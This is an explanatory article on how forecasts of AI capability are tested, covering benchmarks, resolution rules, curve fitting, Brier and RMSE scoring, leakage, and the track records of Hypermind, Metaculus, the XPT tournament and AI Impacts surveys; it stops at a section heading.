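# Testing forecasts of AI capability against what happened

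## How a forecast of AI capability is tested

A forecast of AI capability is a dated claim about what AI systems will be able to do. It may be a number (the best model will score 80% on a certain mathematics test by 30 June), a milestone with a probability, or the rate at which some measured quantity will keep growing. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies have published such claims for years, and many can now be compared with what happened. The comparison needs rules about which results count, because published results for what looks like the same model on the same test can differ by 20 points or more, depending on the software around the model, the computing power it gets and the exact version.

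### Benchmarks

Most of the record consists of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, which lets people compare one model with another and this year's models with last year's. The MATH benchmark, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Each has a single final answer, so a program can mark it by exact match. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which covers 57 subjects at levels from elementary to professional. Its questions offer four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes. A score of 30% on MMLU is therefore only slightly better than guessing, while the same score on MATH means that the model solved nearly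 a third of the problems.

Later benchmarks test agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They chose SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench because these require repeated interaction with an environment but have easily verified solutions. FrontierMath returned to the question-and-answer format, with far harder questions. According to The Decoder, the research institute Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, and more than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems.

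| Benchmark or dataset | What it holds |
|---|---|
| MATH | High-school competition problems in mathematics, marked by exact match |
| MMLU | Four-option exam questions in 57 subjects |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reported bugs in real software projects, which the model must fix; people have verified every problem |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity tasks meant to represent real-world work |
| RE-Bench | Research engineering tasks in machine learning; a score of 1 equals the human expert baseline |
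| OSWorld | Open-ended tasks that an agent carries out in a real computer environment |
| FrontierMath | New, unpublished and very hard mathematics problems |
| AI Index | Stanford University's yearly report, which collects benchmark results and other statistics on AI |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | A database of model scores on many benchmarks, from which Epoch AI estimates a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index |
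| METR's task data | Working times of skilled people and success rates of models on the same tasks, from which the evaluation group METR derives time horizons (the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate) |

### Backtests and forward tests

A forward test scores a forecast recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, treat this as the gold standard but note that the answer can take months or years to arrive. A backtest avoids the wait by giving a forecasting method only the data that existed at some past date and comparing its output with what came later. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, illustrates this in its post *Backtesting with LLMs* with the stock-picking rule that companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings are undervalued. Anyone with old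 price data can apply that rule to 2010 and see what it would have earned.

FutureSearch points out that nobody can backtest a human trader, or test them on past events as if the outcome were unknown, because the trader cannot forget Brexit in order to say what they would have done before it. The same is true of a crowd or a panel of researchers forecasting AI capability, so their forecasts can only be tested against later results. A formula that predicts future scores from past scores can be tested against later results or backtested.

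A backtest is more likely than a forward test to make a forecasting method look better than it is, because a person can try thirty formulas on old scores and report the best one, which will partly fit noise. FutureSearch concedes that trading rules that were profitable on past data rarely stay profitable. A forward test can mislead in the same way if the forecaster publishes thirty forecasts and later cites only the most accurate one.

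### Fixing the question

People could disagree about the answer to "Will AI be good at mathematics by 2027?" A usable question specifies the benchmark and its version, the score threshold, the deadline, and whose reported score counts. The decision about what the outcome was is called the resolution, and the rule for making it must be set before anyone makes a forecast.

OpenAI's launch of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 shows how much a forecast's result can depend on that rule. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement page. The first copy listed a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a rival model, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. About three hours later the figure was 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. A question on whether the page gave Fable 5.1 more than 80% would have resolved yes,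 then no, then yes, in about thirty hours. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

The gap can be much larger when the harness changes. The harness is the software through which a model receives a task, uses tools and submits its answer. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its reasoning benchmark, the model scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. If a resolution rule names only the benchmark, forecasters can dispute which of these scores, 37 points apart, should count.

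Even the number of tasks in a benchmark can vary. OpenAI (2025) reported its o3 model's SWE-bench Verified results on 477 tasks, leaving out 23 that would not run on its systems. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%, depending on how it would have done on the missing tasks. That difference hardly matters for a forecast of "roughly 70%", but it can decide the outcome of a question with a threshold of exactly 70%.

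### Freezing the data and finding the frontier

The next step is to pick a cut-off date and use nothing from after it. In a forward test, later data don't exist yet, but in a backtest the tester has to exclude them, often by using an expanding window. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted their curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This yields several tests from one dataset, but the tests are short. Some of theirs covered only two months, and they acknowledge that this gives little evidence about forecasts over longer periods.

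A test should also use the data as they stood at the time. Paleka and colleagues give an example from finance. Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest of a 2001 trading rule may use numbers that no trader had. The same mistake is easy to make with benchmark tables. If someone runs a 2023 model through a 2025 harness and records the result under the model's 2023 release date, the table contains a score that nobody had seen in 2023.

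Most forecasts concern the frontier score, the best result any model had reached on a benchmark by a given date. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. Suppose three models score 40% in January, 35% in March and 52% in June. The frontier is 40% from January until June, when it rises to 52%, and the March model is excluded. Pimpale and colleagues prefer the frontier to the average model because it determines what people can automate at a given time. However, using the frontier leaves a small sample, since few models set a record.

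Testing a forecast also requires deciding which results count as records, because scores depend on elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and extra computation to get a model's best result. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own simple setup, while the best known public setup using the same model reached 62.2%. A forecaster who fits a trend to scores from simple setups and tests it against a score from an elaborate one would be off by about 29 points in this case, even with no change in capability.

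### Announcement date and release date

Each score on a trend also needs a date, and companies often publish a model's scores months before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported the same day that the company had not said when customers would get it. OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it.

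Dating o3's score to December instead of April moves it 117 days earlier. If the top score on a benchmark rises by 30 points a year, it rises almost 10 points in that time. A forecaster who uses the December date will therefore find progress ahead of the trend, but may find it on schedule with the April date.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April scored lower than the version it announced in December. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the ARC Prize Foundation's series, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December model scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. (At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, too few to rank.)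 OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the two were different models and that the released one did not have the same amount of computation available per task. There was a similar drop on FrontierMath, where The Decoder gives 25.2% for o3 at the announcement and Dataconomy (2025) reports that Epoch AI's test found about 10%. That gap may come from the test setup as well as from the version.

The announcement date is better for testing what existed inside a laboratory, and the release date is better for testing what other people could use and check. Pimpale and colleagues use the official public release date. A tester can't defend attributing the score announced in December to the product released in April, or choosing the date after seeing which one makes the forecast look better.

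### Drawing the curve

Once the question, data and dates are fixed, the simplest way to make a forecast is trend extrapolation. This method assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its past rate, but "past rate" can mean more than one thing.

Suppose the frontier score on a benchmark was 50%, 70% and 85% in three successive years. The best-fitting straight line rises by 17.5 points a year and passes through the average, 68.3%, in the middle year. In the fourth year, two years after the middle one, the line reaches 68.3 + 2 × 17.5, or about 103%, which is above the maximum score of 100%.

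A sigmoid avoids this. It is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. The usual way to fit one is to convert each score p (as a fraction) to the logistic scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line to the results. The three scores become 0, 0.85 and 1.73. Their line rises by about 0.87 a year and reaches 2.60 in the fourth year, which converts back to about 93%.

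The straight line and the sigmoid both pass within two percentage points of all three known scores, so those scores give almost no reason to prefer one, but their forecasts for the next year differ by 10 points. The forecast therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as the data. The sigmoid doesn't always give the lower forecast. For early scores of 5, 10 and 15%, the straight line gives 20% next and the sigmoid about 25%, because a sigmoid is still getting steeper at low scores.

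The forecaster must also choose a ceiling. If 5% of the invented benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%. With the ceiling set at 95%, the same logistic method forecasts 91% instead of the earlier 93%. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, where models can outscore the human baseline of 1. They set that ceiling at 1.67, based on estimates by RE-Bench's makers of the best achievable performance. As scores near the ceiling, a benchmark also approaches saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the top models, so a forecast can be very accurate but provide little information.

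### Scoring the error

The standard summary for numerical forecasts is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a forecaster predicted 60%, 72% and 90% on three benchmarks and the results were 63%, 68% and 78%. The errors are 3, 4 and 12 percentage points. Their squares are 9, 16 and 144, which average 56.3, so the RMSE is 7.5 points. The plain average of the errors is 6.3 points. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors extra weight, which is sensible if large errors do the most harm.

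A forecast on a yes-or-no question is a probability, usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to "some model passes 90% on this benchmark by December" scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25.

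Forecasters get the best Brier score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, whereas reporting 100% would give a worse expected score of 0.30. But the forecasts with the best expected score don't always give the best chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who faces many questions that all depend on one election. Betting everything on one winner gives an even chance of a very good total score and an even chance of a very bad one, and a calibrated rival will probably not rank first. Questions about AI can be correlated in the same way, since a single strong model may settle a dozen of them at once.

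Forecasts are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gave 80% to each of 20 events and 16 happened, the forecasts were well calibrated at that level. If only 11 happened, the forecaster was overconfident. Likewise, about nine in ten 90% intervals should contain the result. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because someone who knows that 30% of such events occur can be calibrated by answering 30% to every question, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Measuring calibration also takes many questions, since a single failed 80% forecast is very weak evidence against the forecaster.

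These scores mean little without something to compare them with. The simplest comparison is the no-change baseline, the forecast that a quantity will stay the same. If the fourth result in the invented series of 50, 70 and 85% is 92%, the no-change baseline of 85% misses by 7 points. The straight-line forecast of 103% misses by 11, so it does worse that year than assuming that progress had stopped. The logistic forecast of 93% misses by 1.

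An expert who studied the field for a month and predicted 90% would have an error of 2 points, easily beating the no-change baseline but losing to a trend extrapolation that anyone could fit in a minute. One such result proves little, but the same pattern over many benchmarks would mean that the month of study had added nothing. For benchmark scores, trend extrapolation is generally the harder baseline to beat. A frontier score can't fall, barring corrections, so the no-change forecast is either exact or too low, and almost anyone who expects moderate progress will beat it over a year or two.

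### Leakage

A backtest is reliable only to the extent that it keeps out knowledge of the outcome. When that knowledge enters the test, which is called leakage, the method looks better than it is. Curve fitting suffers from a mild form of leakage because the researcher knows what happened after the cut-off date, even though the data stop there. For example, a researcher in 2026 who tests a sigmoid on scores from 2021 to 2024 may have picked the sigmoid because they already knew that those scores flattened out near the top.

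This differs from benchmark contamination, where the test questions appear in a model's training data. Contamination raises the score that a forecast has to predict. Fortune (2025) explains that FrontierMath uses new, unpublished problems to prevent this, but also reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark before announcing a record on it.

Leakage is worst when the forecaster is a language model. A model trained on text up to mid-2025 may simply recall the winner when asked to "forecast" the 2024 US presidential election. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions and found that instructions to ignore everything after a given date failed systematically. Structured reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

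The obvious remedy is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers state these dates as guidance for users and don't guarantee them. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and reported no knowledge of a Biden–Xi meeting that year. When its instructions said that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, though Paleka and colleagues add that it may have guessed, since the press had discussed a visit in October. The release date is a safer limit, because a model whose weights stay fixed can't have learned of later events.

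A search engine can also leak later information to the model, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles on US electoral procedure, which had no special link to that date until the Capitol riot of 2021. To prevent this, FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when the question is asked, and later lets the model search only those pages.

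The choice of questions can reveal the answers. If a tester in 2025 collects only questions that have already resolved, and one is whether any model will pass 90% on some benchmark before 2030, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that answers could be deduced this way for at least 3.8% of one published question set and at least 10% of another. The model being tested may also have had access to old human forecasts. People have bet since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model that matches the crowd's forecast on that question may have had access to the crowd's odds.

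Even a little leakage can greatly improve a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as moving the leak-free forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the original, and the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². For example, if the leak-free forecast was 40% and the event happened, the score is 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. This drop is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would have brought. The effect is largest when the outcome was surprising, which is also when a good forecast would be most impressive.

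Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is inconclusive. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so that none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because a model's training data is more relevant to the world just after its cutoff than to the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie propose two other tests. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because memorised outcomes stop there, whereas legitimate knowledge becomes outdated gradually. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question. Both tests detected leakage that Zhang and Stadie had deliberately planted in pairs of models.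 In five models with suspicious before-and-after gaps, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, although small samples could have hidden a jump.

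## Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 of exam benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, ran one of the earliest forward tests of AI forecasts. In 2021 he commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and he later publicly reviewed the results.

### The Hypermind forecasts

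The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 (recognising what is happening in a video) and a test using CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the model. Forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check their 90% intervals as well as their central forecasts. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first year's results.

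| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The root-mean-square error across the four forecasts is 19.6 points, but only 6.5 without MATH. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The crowd expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. If the 90% intervals were well calibrated and the four results were independent, two or more results would fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time. The results weren't independent, though, because a good year for language models raises scores on both MATH and MMLU.

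The MMLU record belonged to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, which Steinhardt heard was a coincidence. If the question had resolved a day earlier, when the MATH record was still about 7%, the crowd's forecast would have been about 6 points too high and the no-change baseline would have been almost exactly right.

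So the size of the 2022 miss depends largely on one date, but the crowd's errors for later years do not. Its median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60%. Minerva scored within that range three years earlier, and by 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Between 60 and 70 people shared $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also capped the width of some distributions, so forecasters couldn't always express great uncertainty. And they may have lacked skill at this kind of question, since most such forecasting concerns geopolitics.

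Steinhardt thought all three complaints plausible, but other forecasts suggested they didn't explain the miss. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, had published his own prediction for MATH, and the result was even further out in his distribution than in the crowd's. Lifland replied that he would have put more weight on high scores if the software had let him, but that 50.3% would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. He was less sure about MMLU, and gave a 40% chance that more flexible software would have brought the result inside his interval. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast MATH with different software that allowed any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

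Steinhardt concluded that progress had been surprising. It surprised him too, since he had found the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 remarkably high when he first saw it. A reader of his post objected that the surprise was partly avoidable. In 2021 people had tried only a few models on MATH, and without the newer prompting methods, so a low score was weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, but thought that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

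### The second year

By 30 June 2023 the highest scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the MMLU record. The MATH record, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues, was set by a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares these results with forecasts from several groups, including his own, which he had registered on 17 July 2022.

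Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and somewhat too low on MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one, gave similar distributions on the same date and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, until 14 August 2022. Their MATH interval contained the result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. In July 2022 their MMLU median was 72.5%, and Steinhardt complained at the time that combining the methods of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%.

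The good forecasts of the second year were all made after Minerva. They show that Steinhardt and the Metaculus users adjusted well to a jump after it happened, which is easier than predicting it.

Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains on MATH to come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his forecast. He had listed better ways of combining many sampled answers, more training data, better chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out intermediate steps), and larger or better-trained models. He could easily imagine these adding 14 points in total. He puts the actual gain at about 18 points and guesses that GPT-4's size and training added 11 and further training on step-by-step solutions added 8, while seeing less mathematical text than Minerva took away 1. He had forgotten that larger models usually also get more data, and that a new model can be worse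 than its predecessor in some respect.

The result on MATH also depended on which methods counted. Steinhardt excluded a method from Lightman and colleagues, which scored about 10 points higher, because it used training data that the benchmark's rules forbid. If he had counted it, his slight overestimate would probably have become an underestimate. A few weeks later another group reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 run code, and readers of his post argued over whether that should count in future. Some pointed out that the human contests ban calculators and that a short script can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer. Others found nothing in the wording of the Metaculus question that ruled it out.

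### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Two benchmarks are a small sample for judging a crowd's forecasts. A larger one comes from 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously, and Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the crowd's forecasts.

The analysis uses a log score, which depends on how much probability the crowd placed around the actual value. Higher is better, and spreading the probability evenly over the whole allowed range scores zero. The crowd's forecasts when the questions closed averaged 0.701, and about 70% of them scored above zero, which is only slightly better than chance. The average over all questions of this type on Metaculus was 2.17. Some of the difference may come from the questions, because forecasters can easily gain points on a question with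 a needlessly wide range by ruling out the absurd values.

To look for bias, the analysis located each result within the crowd's distribution. If a crowd is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, results should fall evenly across the percentiles, with as many below the 50th as above. Over all the questions they did. The picture changed once the questions were in separate categories:

| Subject | How the crowd's forecasts compared with events |
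|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing hardware | Too high |
| Number of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The pooled result therefore hid errors in opposite directions. This could mean that AI improved quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere came more slowly. According to the analysis, this interpretation is doubtful because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. Several hardware questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, and nobody else had thoroughly checked the calculations.

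When the crowd expected too much, it tended to be far off. If its forecasts had been calibrated, one in five of the results below its median would have fallen below its 10th percentile, but more than half did. None of the largest errors seemed to come from a paper published just before the deadline, as Minerva was. Accuracy didn't depend on how far ahead the crowd was forecasting or on whether 25 or 100 people took part.

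### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, including superforecasters and subject experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics over periods from a couple of years to the end of the century. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these dangers could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold distinctive views about the distant future.

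*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage design in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and the written arguments behind them. Prizes rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions too far in the future to settle, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

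Discussion did not reliably produce agreement. Participants estimated when an "advanced AI" meeting four set criteria would exist. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' median estimates grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered this question, and only five answered one about artificial general intelligence.

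By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, the only new benchmark here, tests whether a model understands long texts.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
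| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the chances given to a score at least as high as the one reached. If so, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions, since results would fall above the forecaster's median as often as below it. On the three benchmarks, the superforecasters averaged 12% and the experts 30%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were much further off. However, the three benchmarks all depend on language models, so they aren't independent tests.

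The Olympiad question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, and the institute counted this as the outcome. The Brier scores are therefore:

- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

These scores are for each group's combined probability, and an individual member may have done much better or worse. Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible.

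The experts' advantage of 0.12 in Brier score looks modest, although they had given the event nearly four times as much probability, because 2.3% and 8.6% are only 6 percentage points apart. If no system had reached gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.0074, a difference of less than 0.01 in the superforecasters' favour. The experts' forecast was therefore better if the true chance in 2022 was above about 5.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. One event can't establish what that chance was, so the case that the superforecasters were too pessimistic depends on the Olympiad and the three benchmarks together.

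The Metaculus crowd, which had forecast MATH and MMLU well, also predicted too late a date for Olympiad gold. According to a comment on Steinhardt's first review, the crowd's forecast moved from ten years away to seven, or about 2029, after Minerva appeared.

### Why simple rules did as well as people

Despite the large gap between the groups on AI, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The differences between groups of participants were not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and these experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

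The climate questions help to explain how the groups came out level. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second. Both groups overestimated progress on these climate technologies, which counts against the idea that either group underestimates technology in general.

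Individual participants did not beat the no-change baseline or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to which questions had resolved. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance to some disaster within two years and it doesn't happen, the forecast scores 0.0009, while a rule that always answers "no" scores a perfect 0. The forecast may have been reasonable, but on such questions a forecaster can beat the rule only in the rare case where the disaster happens.

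Taking the median forecast of a group improved accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. The improvement was about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

This comparison covers all 38 questions, most of which were not about AI, so it does not show that a no-change forecast does as well as experts on AI benchmarks. On the Olympiad question, a no-change forecast puts the probability of gold at zero and scores exactly 1, worse than either group. Taking the median also can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone's forecasts on these AI questions were too low.

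Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions showed no link to beliefs about existential risk, so the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks don't discredit their low estimates of long-term danger, and their record elsewhere doesn't support those estimates. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

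### Possible causes of the low forecasts

Forecasters may have paid too little attention to trends in the resources behind AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's range for yearly growth in training spending was 34% to 91%, and the superforecasters' was 6.4% to 11%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, and growth of 34% multiplies it by 4.3. The superforecasters also expected slower improvement in algorithms than Epoch AI did.

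Low forecasts of spending growth fit the low benchmark forecasts, but they can't account for the gap between superforecasters and experts, because the experts' range for spending growth, 5.7% to 19.5%, was also far below Epoch AI's. (That group included experts on other risks, so AI specialists alone may have answered differently.) The Metaculus record doesn't fit this explanation well either, since forecasters there overestimated hardware and still underestimated benchmarks. Even a forecaster who knew how fast spending would grow would have had to guess how that would affect scores on MATH.

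MATH scores showed hardly any trend before June 2022. Minerva then raised the score from 7% to 50% with methods that earlier attempts had not used, and extrapolating from the earlier scores would not have predicted the jump. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their not having foreseen Minerva. The experts gave higher forecasts, perhaps only because they had heard of Minerva in time.

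A sudden jump is a much weaker excuse for later errors. XPT participants could revise their answers until the end of October, four months after Minerva, and at least one of them cited Steinhardt's first review as a warning against underestimating progress on MATH. The superforecasters' final forecast still gave the eventual result a 9.3% chance. Hypermind's second miss on MMLU also came after the jump, and Steinhardt attributes the gain on that benchmark mainly to larger models, which he had expected.

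The remaining possible explanation is the superforecasters' unfamiliarity with AI. Hadshar warned in 2023 that there was little evidence that their skill, shown mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, would carry over to technical fields. The XPT results are consistent with this warning, since the experts gave a higher probability than the superforecasters to what happened on all four questions. Steinhardt's ranking for the second year is also consistent with it. He put Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He could rank the XPT groups only provisionally, because they had forecast 2024 and he was writing in August 2023, so he compared their forecasts with Metaculus's forecasts for the coming year. The later results confirmed his order for the two groups.

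*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's work that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The researchers' improvement is less certain than this suggests, because for the first year Steinhardt had no recorded forecasts from them, only his own expectations and hallway conversations. He thinks that people who register forecasts are more likely to be right than people who just chat about the subject, and that people take more care when they make a formal prediction for money. Either effect could make researchers appear to improve even if their understanding had not changed.

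Familiarity with the field wasn't enough. Steinhardt's group had built MATH, and he still didn't expect the first jump. The XPT's experts gave each of the four outcomes less than even odds. But forecasters who followed the field closely did take in new results sooner, and this seems the best-supported part of the explanation. Taking in results sooner would matter less for forecasts made only a year ahead, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a later one-year survey were mostly close.

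## What surveys of AI researchers predicted, and when it happened

If following the field closely helps people forecast AI, AI researchers should do well. The longest record of their forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. Some of the dates predicted in the first survey have passed. Others are decades away, so those predictions can only be compared with the answers in later surveys.

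### The four surveys

For the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts repeated nearly all the questions between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and received 738 responses (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). For the third survey, in October 2023, the group invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and 2,778 people responded (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

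AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, so even the newest results describe what researchers thought almost two years earlier. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts sent the invitation to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers.

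Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as writing a school essay, and particular jobs, such as driving a truck. They also estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of the sample. In 2023, each of the 39 tasks received about 250 estimates.

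### How the wording changes the date

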